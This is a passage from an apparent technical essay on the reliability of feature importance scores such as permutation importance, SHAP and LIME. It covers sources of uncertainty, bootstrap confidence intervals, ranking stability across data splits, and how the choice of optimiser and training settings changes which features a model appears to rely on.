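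An analyst can estimate how high a score can get by chance with PIMP, a method Ewald and colleagues describe. She shuffles the outcomes, trains a model on the shuffled data, computes permutation importance and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks the link between features and outcome but preserves the correlations among the features. To judge the highest of 1,000 scores, she should compare it with the highest score from each shuffled dataset, because comparing it only with the same feature's shuffled scores would not account for the feature having been picked for its high score.

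### What an error bar can cover

A score can vary for at least three reasons:

1. Computing it may involve random draws, such as the shuffles in permutation importance or the altered inputs in LIME.
2. The analyst averages over a finite set of test cases, and other cases would give a different average.
3. She trained the model on one sample, and another sample would have produced another model.

I will call these computing error, test-set error and retraining error.

 

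The regression on 50 rows went wrong because of retraining error, the source of error that common error bars most often leave out.

An example in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, gives a blood measurement labelled s5 an importance of 0.204 ± 0.050 and body mass index 0.176 ± 0.048. The number after the ± is the standard deviation over 30 shuffles of the same test rows, with the same trained model. The manual says that this number describes the variation for that specific model, but a reader could easily take the figures for statements about patients in general. The standard deviation also overstates the uncertainty that shuffling leaves in the average importance, which for s5 is only about $0.050/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.009$.

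Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed more sophisticated intervals for LIME and Kernel SHAP, which also cover only computing error. Slack and colleagues make the weighted regression inside both methods Bayesian, assuming that

$$f(z) = \phi \cdot z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $\phi$ contains the importance scores, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of $z$. The error $\varepsilon$ is the mismatch between the linear formula and the model, so $\sigma^2$ does not measure noise in the real outcomes. The regression yields a 95 percent credible interval for each score, a range that contains the score with 95 percent probability given the model outputs so far.

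For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 altered inputs overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most to the model. With 2,000 altered inputs, the intervals were narrow enough to show that sex mattered most. An analyst can therefore use the intervals to see when she has drawn too few inputs, and Slack and colleagues derive a formula for how many more she needs. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many inputs.

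Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by checking how often those computed from 100 altered inputs contained the scores computed from 10,000. Across 13 sets of cases, from criminal records to photographs, they did so 91 to 97 percent of the time for LIME and 88 to 98 percent for Kernel SHAP. The intervals are therefore fairly accurate, but both sets of scores come from the same trained model. They also prove that the uncertainty in the scores shrinks to zero as the number of altered inputs grows, and this is true however few rows the model was trained on. With enough altered inputs, the analyst with the model $0.6x_1 + 0.9x_2$ would get extremely narrow intervals around the wrong scores.

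Other methods deal with test-set error. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) constructs intervals for the ranks of features, but can handle only one source of uncertainty at a time. For permutation importance, the choice of cases caused more variation than the number of shuffles. Test-set error can be small even when retraining error is large. In one experiment, *φ-Table* (2025) computed SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 cases and compared them with a ranking from up to 600. The rankings were already stable with few cases, which is reassuring about the choice of cases to explain, but the experiment doesn't show how much the rankings would change if the model were trained on different cases.

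### What retraining adds

To measure retraining error, the analyst has to train more than one model. The usual method is to draw many bootstrap samples of her rows, train a new model on each and compute its scores. In the 50-row regression, the fitted gap would vary between refits with a standard deviation of roughly 0.9, and she would see that her data do not determine the ranking.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, turned this into confidence intervals. They average the permutation importance $\text{PI}_d$ over $m$ refits and estimate the variance of the average as

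$$\widehat{\text{Var}} = \left(\frac{1}{m} + c\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\bigl(\text{PI}_d - \overline{\text{PI}}\bigr)^2$$

If every refit used new data, $c$ would be zero and this would be the textbook formula. Refits on resampled data share many rows, so they resemble each other more than refits on new data would. To correct for this, Molnar and colleagues set $c$ to the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. With 15 refits, each trained on 63 percent of the data and tested on the rest, $c$ is 0.58 and the interval is about three times as wide as it would be with $c$ at zero.

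Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with 100 or 1,000 rows, using linear models, decision trees and random forests. Nominal 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained their target only 25 to 68 percent of the time without the correction, and 67 to 99 percent with it. Training on new data for every refit gave 94 or 95 percent coverage, but an analyst with one dataset cannot do this. Adding more refits made coverage worse, because the intervals kept narrowing although the data contained no more information. They recommend about 15 refits.

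| Error bar | Computing error | Test-set error | Retraining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues' intervals | Yes | No | No |
| The ± in scikit-learn's example | Yes | No | No |
| Spread across test cases, one model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refits without correction | Yes | In part | In part |
| Refits with correction | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |

Software is beginning to make the difference explicit. The R package described in *xplainfi* (2026) accepts either a trained model or an untrained learning algorithm together with a resampling plan. It provides the corrected intervals only for the untrained algorithm, because they depend on differences between refits.

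Missing values can keep the stated uncertainty from reflecting how limited the data are, even when an analyst retrains the model. If she fills each gap with a single guess, every refit treats that guess as a real measurement. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) extended the corrected intervals to SHAP and to data with missing values. In their simulations, filling each gap once made the estimated variance too small, while filling it several times with different plausible values usually brought coverage close to that of complete data. They also deleted 40 percent of the values in a dataset of 1,599 wines. Filling the gaps with averages raised the squared error only from 0.41 to 0.48, but drastically understated the importance of alcohol, the top feature.

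### What retraining misses

Molnar and colleagues' intervals target the average importance over all the models that the same learning algorithm would produce from different samples, not the importance in the data-generating process. If the algorithm tends to make the same mistake, the refits share it and the interval does not get wider. The LOCO intervals of Williamson and colleagues target the true importance, but they are valid only if the models' error falls fast enough as the sample grows.

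The two correlated features show how large the difference can be. Suppose the analyst switches to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients to the squared errors:

$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{50}\bigl(y_i - w_1 x_{i1} - w_2 x_{i2}\bigr)^2 + 10\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

The penalty pulls the coefficients together, shrinking the gap between them to about a fifth of its size in ordinary regression. The gap's standard deviation falls from 0.89 to 0.18, so the scores look much more stable, although the average excess risk is about 0.04 for both methods. Shrinking the gap doesn't change its sign, so the ranking is still wrong in about 29 percent of samples. The average gap also falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a 95 percent interval based on the smaller standard deviation would contain the true gap less than half the time.

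Forests can have a similar bias. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature completely determined the outcome and a second, independent feature was irrelevant. A random forest reached 100 percent accuracy but assigned 16 percent of the importance to the irrelevant feature, whereas a single decision tree assigned it none. This is probably because forests usually consider only a random selection of features at each split, which forces some trees to use the irrelevant one. If so, retraining the forest would reproduce the error.

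The bootstrap also treats the sample as if it were the population, so it cannot by itself reveal that an association arose by chance. The irrelevant feature in the example had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome in 50 rows. Across bootstrap samples, that correlation varies around 0.48 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which gives an interval from roughly 0.27 to 0.69 and excludes the true correlation of zero. If the analyst repeats the search through all 1,000 features in each bootstrap sample, other features will often rank first, but their correlations will be high as well.

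### Removing rows and removing features

If scarce data is what makes importance scores unreliable, a model that is inaccurate for another reason may still give reliable ones. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, tested this by making models less accurate, either by removing rows, roughly halving the data each time, or by removing features, starting with the most important. At every step they trained random forests on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the average ranking of the remaining features with the ranking from the full data.

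The first experiments used three synthetic datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 20 independent features. The label depended on whether a weighted sum of the features passed a threshold, and the weights were proportional to 1, 2, 3, up to 20, so the correct ranking was known. Removing rows changed the ranking slowly while the AUC was above about 0.8 and rapidly below that. Removing features instead left the ranking of the rest about as stable at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 as at higher values.

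Lee and colleagues explain the result by counting informative rows. A forest can learn that one feature has a larger weight than another only from rows where the two features differ and the other features bring the sum close enough to the threshold for that difference to decide the label. The share of such rows is roughly proportional to the gap between the two weights. For neighbouring features, the gap is 1/210 of the total weight, so by this rough calculation about 48 of 10,000 rows are informative, but a sample of 100 may contain none. Hiding other features from the forest does not remove these rows.

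In three of six real medical datasets, rankings were more stable when features were removed than when rows were removed. The other three showed the reverse. The difference was statistically significant in only two datasets. Rankings were more stable under row removal in data on inflammatory bowel disease, and under feature removal in data on heart abnormalities. Lee and colleagues suspected that correlated features explained the mixed results, since removing one feature can make its substitute genuinely more important. When they deleted highly correlated features beforehand, 16 of 20 comparisons shifted in favour of removing features.

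The small size of the real datasets is another possible explanation. Removing an informative feature that is independent of the others turns its contribution into noise. Suppose this raises the noise variance from 1 to 5 in the regression with two correlated features. With 50 rows, the share of samples that give the wrong ranking then rises from 29 to 40 percent, but with 5,000 rows it is still only 0.6 percent. The synthetic datasets had enough rows for the extra noise to have little effect, while the real ones had between 198 and 1,569. With so few rows, the rankings from the full data may also have been wrong, so a changed ranking was not necessarily a worse one. The experiment therefore supports using scores from an inaccurate model when data are plentiful and important features are missing, but it gives little support for doing so with a few hundred patients.

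### A hundred splits of the same data

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested stability more broadly in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* They randomly split each dataset into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, trained the models, ranked the features, and repeated this 100 times. They used about a dozen datasets each for classification and regression. The models ranged from linear regressions and single trees to forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and the scores included permutation importance, Shapley values and several gradient methods.

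One of their measures of stability is the average overlap between the top $k$ features of two rankings:

$$\text{Average overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{s_1}{1} + \frac{s_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{s_k}{k}\right)$$

Here $s_d$ is the number of features that both rankings place in their top $d$. The measure is 1 when both rankings have the same top $k$ features in the same order. Disagreement about first place lowers it more than disagreement about tenth place.

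The rankings were often unstable, more so than the predictions. On one dataset of DNA measurements, rankings from permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, but those from every other method were below 0.3. Each training set contained 70 percent of the same data, so any two shared about 70 percent of their rows. Rankings from entirely separate samples would probably have agreed even less.

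Gan and colleagues found no general association between accuracy and stability. Within a dataset, the more accurate methods did not usually give more stable rankings, and the relationship was significant in only two datasets. One of these was a genomics dataset with 71 rows and 4,088 features, on which neural networks had poor accuracy and stability close to zero. Across datasets, several individual methods showed a positive relationship between accuracy and stability, but none was significant after correction for multiple tests. With only about a dozen datasets, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

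Simple models had no consistent advantage either. Permutation importance with forests was sometimes more stable than the coefficients of a linear model, and the most stable method changed from dataset to dataset. The most stable method can also depend on how stability is measured. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models with 20 random seeds and compared their SHAP rankings of 47 features. The linear model was the most stable over the full ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for forests and boosted trees. The forests and boosted trees were the most stable for the top five features, and their rankings varied mainly among the many features that hardly mattered.

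### Why accuracy helps in some studies

Gan and colleagues treat stability as necessary for a reliable score but do not claim that it is sufficient. Instability is a good reason to distrust a ranking, but stability does not show that the ranking is correct. Listing features alphabetically gives a perfectly stable ranking that has nothing to do with their importance. The ridge regression was more stable than ordinary regression but ranked the features wrongly just as often.

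Liu and Udell (2020) found in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* that the quality of rankings rose with accuracy, which seems to conflict with Gan and colleagues' finding. Liu and Udell used 25 datasets and lowered accuracy by training on smaller and smaller shares of the rows, with 200 bootstrap samples at each size. Training on fewer rows makes a model less accurate and its ranking less stable. Gan and colleagues kept the share of training rows constant and compared methods or datasets, so accuracy varied for other reasons, such as how noisy the outcomes were or how well a method suited the data.

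Liu and Udell also measured "trueness", the share of runs that produced the most common top three features. This share sets an upper limit on how often the runs could have been right, but it is calculated without the true ranking, so a method that always gave the same wrong top three would get a perfect result. The simulated loan applications are better evidence that accuracy helps, because the scores of more accurate networks agreed better with known effects.

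Lee and colleagues suggest removing some rows and seeing whether accuracy falls, to tell whether low accuracy comes from too few rows or from missing features. If small cuts make no difference, they reason, the data are probably sufficient. The regression with two correlated features shows how this check can miss errors in the ranking. Going from 100 rows to 50 raises the expected test error only from about 1.02 to 1.04, a difference too small to detect with most test sets, but it raises the share of samples with the wrong ranking from 21 to 29 percent. The analyst would learn more by checking whether the ranking changes when she removes the rows.

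## Whether the optimiser decides which features count

To test whether a model's feature ranking is stable, analysts normally retrain the model on different rows of data but with the same optimiser, so they cannot tell from the refits whether that optimiser tends to favour certain features.

She can choose among several optimisers for a neural network. Gradient descent computes how steeply the training loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a random batch of cases at each step, which takes much less computation than using every case. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a small gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the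 step across the matrix's directions.

### Stopping short and preferring one good fit

An optimiser can change the scores by stopping before it reaches the best fit. Bottou and Bousquet call the excess risk this adds the optimisation error. An optimiser can also change the scores when many fits are equally good and it tends to reach one kind, a tendency called implicit bias.

Stopping training early affects how important features look, even in linear regression. Suppose the outcome is again $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ plus noise and the features have a correlation of 0.95, but the data are now unlimited. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error starts from zero weights with a step size of 0.5. It learns the sum of the weights almost at once, because the features usually move together, but it learns their difference slowly. After 10 steps the weights are about 0.81 and 0.69, so the features look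 almost equally important. After 100 steps they are about 0.98 and 0.52.

The excess risk after 10 steps is only 0.004, so the problem is hard to detect from the test error. More training fixes it, and every optimiser that converges reaches the same weights, because this regression has a single best fit.

With the twin thermometers, many pairs of weights give the same best fit. If gradient descent starts from zero, it always changes the two weights by equal amounts, so the model averages the two readings. An optimiser that changes one weight at a time can put all the weight on the first thermometer. More training would not make the two models' importance scores agree.

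### Three classifiers from one training point

The smallest example of implicit bias needs only one training case. Let its features be $x = (1, 2)$ and its label positive, and let the classifier compute $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predict the positive class if the result is above zero. Both weights start at zero, and the loss is the usual logistic one, $\ln(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$. The downhill direction is then

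$$-\nabla_w \ln(1 + e^{-w\cdot x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{w\cdot x}}\,(1, 2)$$

The fraction in front shrinks as training proceeds, but the direction never changes. Gradient descent therefore moves along $(1, 2)$. Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so it moves along $(1, 1)$. Adam also moves along $(1, 1)$ here, if we ignore a small constant in its formula. The second gradient is always twice the first, and Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which cancels the factor of 2. Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, so it moves along $(0, 1)$.

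Suppose each method stops when the output reaches 30, where the loss is practically zero:

| Optimiser | Weights | First feature's share of the output | Length of the weights | Largest weight | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6 and 12 | 20% | 13.4 | 12 | 18 |
| Sign descent, idealised Adam | 10 and 10 | 33% | 14.1 | 10 | 20 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | 0 and 15 | 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 |

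All three classifiers fit the data perfectly. If both features average zero, each feature's SHAP score is its contribution to the output, so the first feature scores 6, 10 or 0 depending on the optimiser. These scores describe the three models correctly, but the single case does not show which model is closest to the truth.

The last three columns show what each optimiser minimises. Of all the weights that produce an output of 30, gradient descent finds those with the smallest length, sign descent those with the smallest maximum, and greedy coordinate descent those with the smallest sum. The units of measurement also affect how the output is split between the features. If the analyst recorded the second feature in units twice as large, the case would become $(1, 1)$, and gradient descent would split the output equally.

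A similar pattern holds for larger datasets that a linear classifier can separate without error. The weights keep growing during training, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the smallest output in favour of the correct class divided by the size of the weights. In 2018 Gunasekar and colleagues related the solution an optimiser reaches to the geometry of its steps, which determines how to measure that size. For gradient descent, it is the length of the weight vector. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that for Adam it is the largest single weight.

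Theory is less settled for neural networks. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a close relative of Adam behaves like gradient descent in some networks. The small constant in the denominator of such methods may explain the difference. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the division rescales all the steps equally, so weights with small gradients no longer get relatively larger steps.

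### A network that ignores a useful feature

In the one-point example, there is no way to tell which feature should count. Vasudeva and colleagues constructed a problem with two informative features and proved that gradient descent ends up using only one.

The cases form three round clusters. In one version, the negative class lies around $(-0.375, 0)$, while half of the positive class lies around $(0.225, 0.3)$ and the other half around $(0.225, -0.3)$, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of the first feature alone classifies 99.4 percent of cases correctly. The second feature helps classify the rest, because a value far from zero in either direction suggests the positive class. The best boundary therefore bends around the negative cluster.

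The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the two features, replaces negative results with zero, and adds to or subtracts from the output according to a fixed sign. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every neuron turns towards the first axis, and the network predicts from the sign of $x_1$ alone. Under sign descent, the neurons that subtract also end up on the first axis, but those that add end up pointing along $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. When there are many neurons, the network predicts the positive class if

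$$3x_1 + |x_2| > 0$$

The difference arises when a neuron responds to both positive clusters, because their gradients push it in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Gradient descent takes a step proportional to the small gradient that remains, so it learns the second feature more slowly than the first. Sign descent takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is.

Permutation importance and SHAP with marginal averaging both give the second feature a score of zero in the first network and a non-zero score in the second. A scientist who trained only the first network might conclude that the feature carries no information. The second network's bent boundary is more accurate, classifying about 99.9 percent of cases correctly, but the gain of half a percentage point is easy to overlook or dismiss.

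The proofs assume unlimited data, a simplified loss and sign descent in place of Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues therefore also trained networks on 5,000 cases from wider clusters, with the ordinary classification loss and full Adam. The boundaries had the same shapes as in the theory, and the test accuracies differed by 0.32 percentage points.

They found a similar contrast in images that showed a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit agreed with the label in 95 percent of training images. When they blacked out the digits, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 21 percent with Adam and 2 percent with SGD, so both networks depended heavily on the digit. They then retrained only the last layer on images where the digit did not help predict the label. Accuracy on the original images rose to 85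 percent with Adam and 71 percent with SGD. Even the SGD network had evidently learned a good deal about vehicles that it hardly used in its predictions.

Vasudeva and colleagues do not recommend Adam for every purpose, and they note that a preference for simple solutions can improve predictions on data like the training data.

### Weights left over from the start of training

Batch size and step size can also matter, even when the optimiser stays the same. Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, studied what happens to the first-layer weights on inputs that are irrelevant to the outcome. In a network without non-linear steps, they prove that each training step on average multiplies such a weight by

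$$1 - \eta a\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] \quad\text{(full data)}, \qquad 1 - \eta a\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2] - \frac{\eta^2}{2b}\,a^2c^2 \quad\text{(SGD)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ is the batch size, $a$ measures how strongly the later layers use the neuron, and $c$ depends on how unevenly the input's squared values are spread over the cases. Both versions shrink the irrelevant weight, but SGD shrinks it more. The ratio of this extra shrinkage to the ordinary shrinkage is proportional to $\eta/b$, so halving the batch size doubles it.

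The extra shrinkage arises because batches differ. Suppose a training step on all the data multiplies the weight by 0.9, a step on one half multiplies it by 0.95, and a step on the other half multiplies it by 0.85. Two steps on the full data multiply the weight by $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while one step on each half multiplies it by $0.95 \times 0.85 = 0.8075$. This small difference accumulates over thousands of steps.

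Without this effect, a network can stop using an irrelevant input while keeping a large first-layer weight on it. If the later layers learn to ignore a neuron early on, $a$ falls to zero and the neuron's weights stop changing, so they stay near their random starting values. Beneventano and colleagues prove that, in a simple kind of network where each input has its own chain of weights, full-batch training rarely removes all the irrelevant inputs in the first layer. With three layers and five irrelevant inputs, the probability that it removes them all is below $3^{-5}$, or about 0.4 percent.

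This distorts scores read from the weights much more than scores based on the network's outputs. If a first-layer weight is 0.8 and the next weight in its chain is zero, the input gets a positive weight-based score, but its SHAP value and permutation importance are both zero. The weight-based score that Woźnica and colleagues used for H2O's neural networks could have this problem. In one experiment, Beneventano and colleagues trained networks with different batch sizes to reproduce the sine of a sum of a few inputs. The networks achieved similar losses, but only those trained with small batches had first-layer weights that clearly distinguished the relevant inputs.

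Gradient attribution can go wrong in a related way. The corner pixels of handwritten digits have the same blank value in every training image, so the training data never change the weights on them. If the network still uses the neurons that receive those pixels, the gradient of its output with respect to a corner pixel can be far from zero. The pixel's permutation importance is correctly zero, because shuffling identical values changes nothing.

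The theorem does not carry over fully to ordinary networks, in which neurons switch on for some cases and off for others. Beneventano and colleagues show that the weights on irrelevant inputs can even grow in these networks. They recommend weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at each step, and prove that it removes the leftover weights with either full-batch training or SGD.

### Forecasting stock volatility with three optimisers

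Unlike these studies, *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) compares importance scores across optimisers on real data. Its models forecast how much a stock's price will fluctuate the next day from the stock's volatility on each of the past 100 days. The data cover S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2024.

They trained a plain multilayer network, a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads the days in order) and a transformer with each of three optimisers, SGD, Adam and Muon. They trained each of the 12 pairs with 13 random seeds and tested the results on 564,795 later observations. The average squared error, as a share of the outcome's variance, was between 0.575 and 0.591 for every pair. A linear formula using average volatility over the past week, month and quarter had a lower error than all of them, at 0.567.

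The 12 pairs allow 66 comparisons of average error. After correcting for multiple testing, Cortesi and colleagues found a significant difference in seven. They note that the other 59 are not necessarily ties. The LSTM had an average error of 0.590 with SGD and 0.577 with Adam, for example, but the SGD errors varied too much between seeds for the difference to be significant. In 31 of the 66 comparisons, a separate test showed that the averages were within 0.005 of each other.

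They then asked whether changing the optimiser moves the predictions further than rerunning the same optimiser does, measured by root-mean-square distance over the test observations. One experiment used the 13 seeds, which varied both the starting weights and the order of the data. Another trained every pair from three sets of starting weights with the data always in the same order, so that different optimisers had identical starting points. Each ratio in the table is the average distance between two optimisers divided by the rerun distance of whichever optimiser varied more.

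| Network and optimisers | Distance, 13 seeds | Ratio, 13 seeds | Distance, matched starts | Ratio, matched starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer, Adam and Muon | 0.054 | 1.35 | 0.055 | 7.77 |
| Convolutional, Adam and Muon | 0.058 | 1.22 | 0.079 | 1.80 |
| LSTM, Adam and Muon | 0.069 | 1.33 | 0.082 | 1.31 |
| LSTM, Adam and SGD | 0.090 | 0.84 | 0.087 | 5.30 |
| Transformer, Adam and Muon | 0.055 | 1.08 | 0.032 | 1.01 |

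When two optimisers started from the same weights, their predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those from reruns with different starting weights. This held in 11 of the 12 comparisons of optimisers within one kind of network. The exception was the transformer with Adam and Muon, where changing the optimiser made no more difference than changing the starting weights. The effect was weaker with 13 seeds. The ratio exceeded 1 in nine of the 12 comparisons, but its 95 percent interval was entirely above 1 in only four.

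The highest ratios partly reflect how Cortesi and colleagues defined a rerun. For the multilayer network with Adam and Muon, the distance between the optimisers was almost the same in both experiments, but the ratio rose from 1.35 to 7.77 because reruns that share the order of the data are much more alike. The results for 13 seeds are therefore more suitable for comparing the effect of the optimiser with the ordinary variation between training runs.

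The distances between the models' predictions are large compared with the differences in accuracy. The multilayer networks trained with SGD and Adam both had typical errors of about 0.627, differing by only 0.00002, but their predictions were 0.059 apart. At least one of them must therefore be 0.03 or more away from the best possible predictor $f^*$. A distance of 0.03 adds only about 0.0009 to a squared error of 0.39, so it barely changes the test error.

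### Which past days seem to matter

Cortesi and colleagues computed SHAP scores for all 100 past days in each of the 13 reruns and compared the median profiles. In the convolutional networks, recent days dominated under every optimiser, but the profiles differed over earlier days. The contrast was greater in the LSTMs. Adam concentrated importance on recent days, while Muon also gave considerable weight to a band of days in the middle of the period. Someone who trained only with Adam could conclude that volatility has a short memory, and 12 more runs with new seeds would not have corrected that conclusion.

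The comparison of profiles includes no formal test. For the LSTMs, Cortesi and colleagues estimated the scores with Kernel SHAP from only 150 observations per rerun. They checked the transformer estimates more thoroughly, by repeating them with a new random seed and with twice as many samples. The ten most important days stayed the same. Volatility on one day is also strongly correlated with volatility on the next, so networks can spread importance over neighbouring days in many ways without changing their predictions much.

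The profiles don't show which optimiser is closer to the truth. The success of the simple linear formula suggests that volatility over the past quarter is useful, but the formula uses only averages, so it can't show which individual days matter. Cortesi and colleagues say the profiles describe how the networks depend on past data and do not identify market mechanisms.

Equally accurate networks can still differ in ways that matter in practice. On the held-out data, Cortesi and colleagues used each network to pick the fifth of stocks with the highest forecast volatility each day. With the multilayer network, 16.5 percent of the portfolio's holdings were replaced per day after training with SGD and 10.7 percent after training with Muon, although returns relative to risk were almost identical. Muon led to the least trading in the multilayer networks, but SGD did in the convolutional networks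 and LSTMs, so neither optimiser produces steadier forecasts in general.

### How much of the difference comes from tuning

The matched experiment used the same starting weights and data order, but each optimiser had its own step size, weight decay and training time. For the multilayer network, the weight decay was 0.91 with Muon, 0.01 with Adam and 0.002 with SGD. The convolutional network trained for 7 passes through the data with SGD and 50 with the others. Cortesi and colleagues therefore compared whole training setups, in which the optimiser was only one of several differences.

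Separate tuning is reasonable, since a step size that suits Adam may be useless for SGD, and practitioners also tune each method separately. But it means that the rule for updating the weights may not explain the whole difference. The multilayer networks also fitted the training data to different degrees, with squared errors of 0.439 for SGD, 0.447 for Adam and 0.450 for Muon. Some of the differences between the networks may come from weight decay or from stopping short of the best fit, rather than from the optimisers reaching different solutions that fit equally well.

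In another experiment, they took a multilayer network already trained with SGD and trained it for 20 more passes, once with the same step size and once with a tenth of it. The smaller steps reduced the training loss further, and the two versions' predictions differed by 0.055, almost as much as the 0.059 between SGD and Adam with matched starts. This suggests that step size can matter about as much as the choice of optimiser, yet an analyst who reports only that she used SGD leaves it out.

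### Choosing an optimiser on purpose

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design and choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, as well as for speed, the usual criterion. In their view, the optimiser helps determine which functions a network can learn in practice, just as the architecture determines which functions it can represent.

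In one example, about forgetting, they trained small networks on three versions of a digit recognition task in succession, each with the pixels in a different order. After training, the networks that used Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another, performed better on average across the three tasks than those that used SGD or a variant of Adam. The Shampoo networks' internal activity also occupied fewer dimensions.

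Their other example, which is directly relevant to feature importance, is a way to train a network so that most weights are close to zero. They propose multiplying each weight's step by $|w|^\beta$, where $\beta$ is positive. Small weights then barely change, and training relies on the weights that are already large. This builds on Power-propagation, an earlier method that achieves the same effect by rewriting the network's weights as powers.

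The one-point example shows how strong this preference can be. Let $\beta = 1$ and start both weights at 0.01, because a weight that starts at zero never changes. With very small steps, each weight grows exponentially, the second at twice the rate of the first. When the output reaches 30, the weights are about 0.4 and 14.8, and the first feature's share is about 1 percent, compared with 20 percent under ordinary gradient descent.

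A biologist who believes that only a few genes affect a disease might want an optimiser that tends to find models using few features, but a short list of important genes would then not be evidence for her belief.

Pascanu and colleagues argue that every training method makes some solutions more likely than others, so it is better to understand these biases and choose them deliberately. This is their reply to the objection that researchers should leave the outcome to the data and not build preferences into training. The argument applies equally to importance scores, because an analyst who uses Adam by default has made an assumption about which features should count, even if she does not know what it is.

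### Different rules from the same data

In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (late 2026) studied what optimisers learn when a rule governs the data. They trained networks to distinguish cats from birds without labels for individual images. The networks received images in groups of four, along with the number of cats in each group. Many labellings of the images fit these counts. Gao and Jiang call each labelling an "explanation", which here does not mean a set of importance scores.

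SGD and Adam started from the same network and used the same batches. In 28 of 32 attempts, both optimisers satisfied all 256 counts, and in all 28 they arrived at different labellings, disagreeing on a median of 90 of the 1,024 images. Because both networks fitted every count in these attempts, this is a clearer case of implicit bias than the volatility forecasts. The networks' accuracy on new images also differed by a median of 4.1 percentage points, but an analyst would need the true labels to discover this.

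In a more controlled experiment, Gao and Jiang removed most of the differences in tuning. They trained a linear classifier on fixed image features in four ways, using the same step size and the same set of learning speeds, and varied only which combinations of predictions were learned fast and which slowly. From each of 24 starting points, the four versions satisfied all the counts but ended with four different labellings. Once a classifier was confident enough, switching to another version no longer changed any label. In this setting at least, switching optimisers late in training would not reveal that switching earlier would have led to different labels.

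However, the choice of optimiser does not always matter. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave small networks a task with 80 useful inputs and 3,044 irrelevant ones, where some cases needed a more complex rule than others. On the hardest cases, all 20 optimiser configurations were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Zhang and Liu then froze the weights on the irrelevant inputs at their starting values, so the networks still received those inputs but could not adapt to them. Accuracy rose to 71 percent with SGD with momentum (which carries over part of each earlier step), 68 percent with Adam and 69 percent with Muon. Hiding the irrelevant inputs after normal training did not help.

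In another task, the outcome depended on whether two hidden signs agreed, as with the two coins. Zhang and Liu varied how many signs were multiplied together to determine the outcome. All three optimisers did well with up to eight signs. With ten, SGD reached 85 percent accuracy, Adam 78 and Muon 75. With 13 or more, all three were close to guessing, although the best possible predictor would have been right at least 90 percent of the time. Every sign was essential to the outcome, but shuffling an input would not have noticeably reduced the accuracy of these networks, so its permutation importance would have been close to zero.

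A third task shows that an optimiser's advantage can depend on what else the network is free to learn. One of three pairs of signs determined the outcome in each case, and the rarest pair did so in only 10 percent of cases. On those cases, Muon's network was right 68 percent of the time and SGD's 56 percent. If shuffling the rare pair reduces accuracy on those cases to 50 percent, it lowers overall accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points for Muon's network and 0.6 for SGD's, so the pair looks three times as important to Muon's network. When Zhang and Liu froze the weights on the background noise, Muon's network reached 84 percent and SGD's 85, and by the same calculation the pair would look about equally important to both. These results come from three seeds, and each condition had its own step size, but Muon's advantage shrank by at least 12 percentage points with every seed.

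## Whether combining many models repairs the scores

An analyst who cannot tell which of several equally accurate networks to trust can combine them instead of choosing one. She can compute importance scores from each model and average the scores, as the Rashomon importance distribution does, or she can average the models' predictions to form an ensemble and compute the scores from that.

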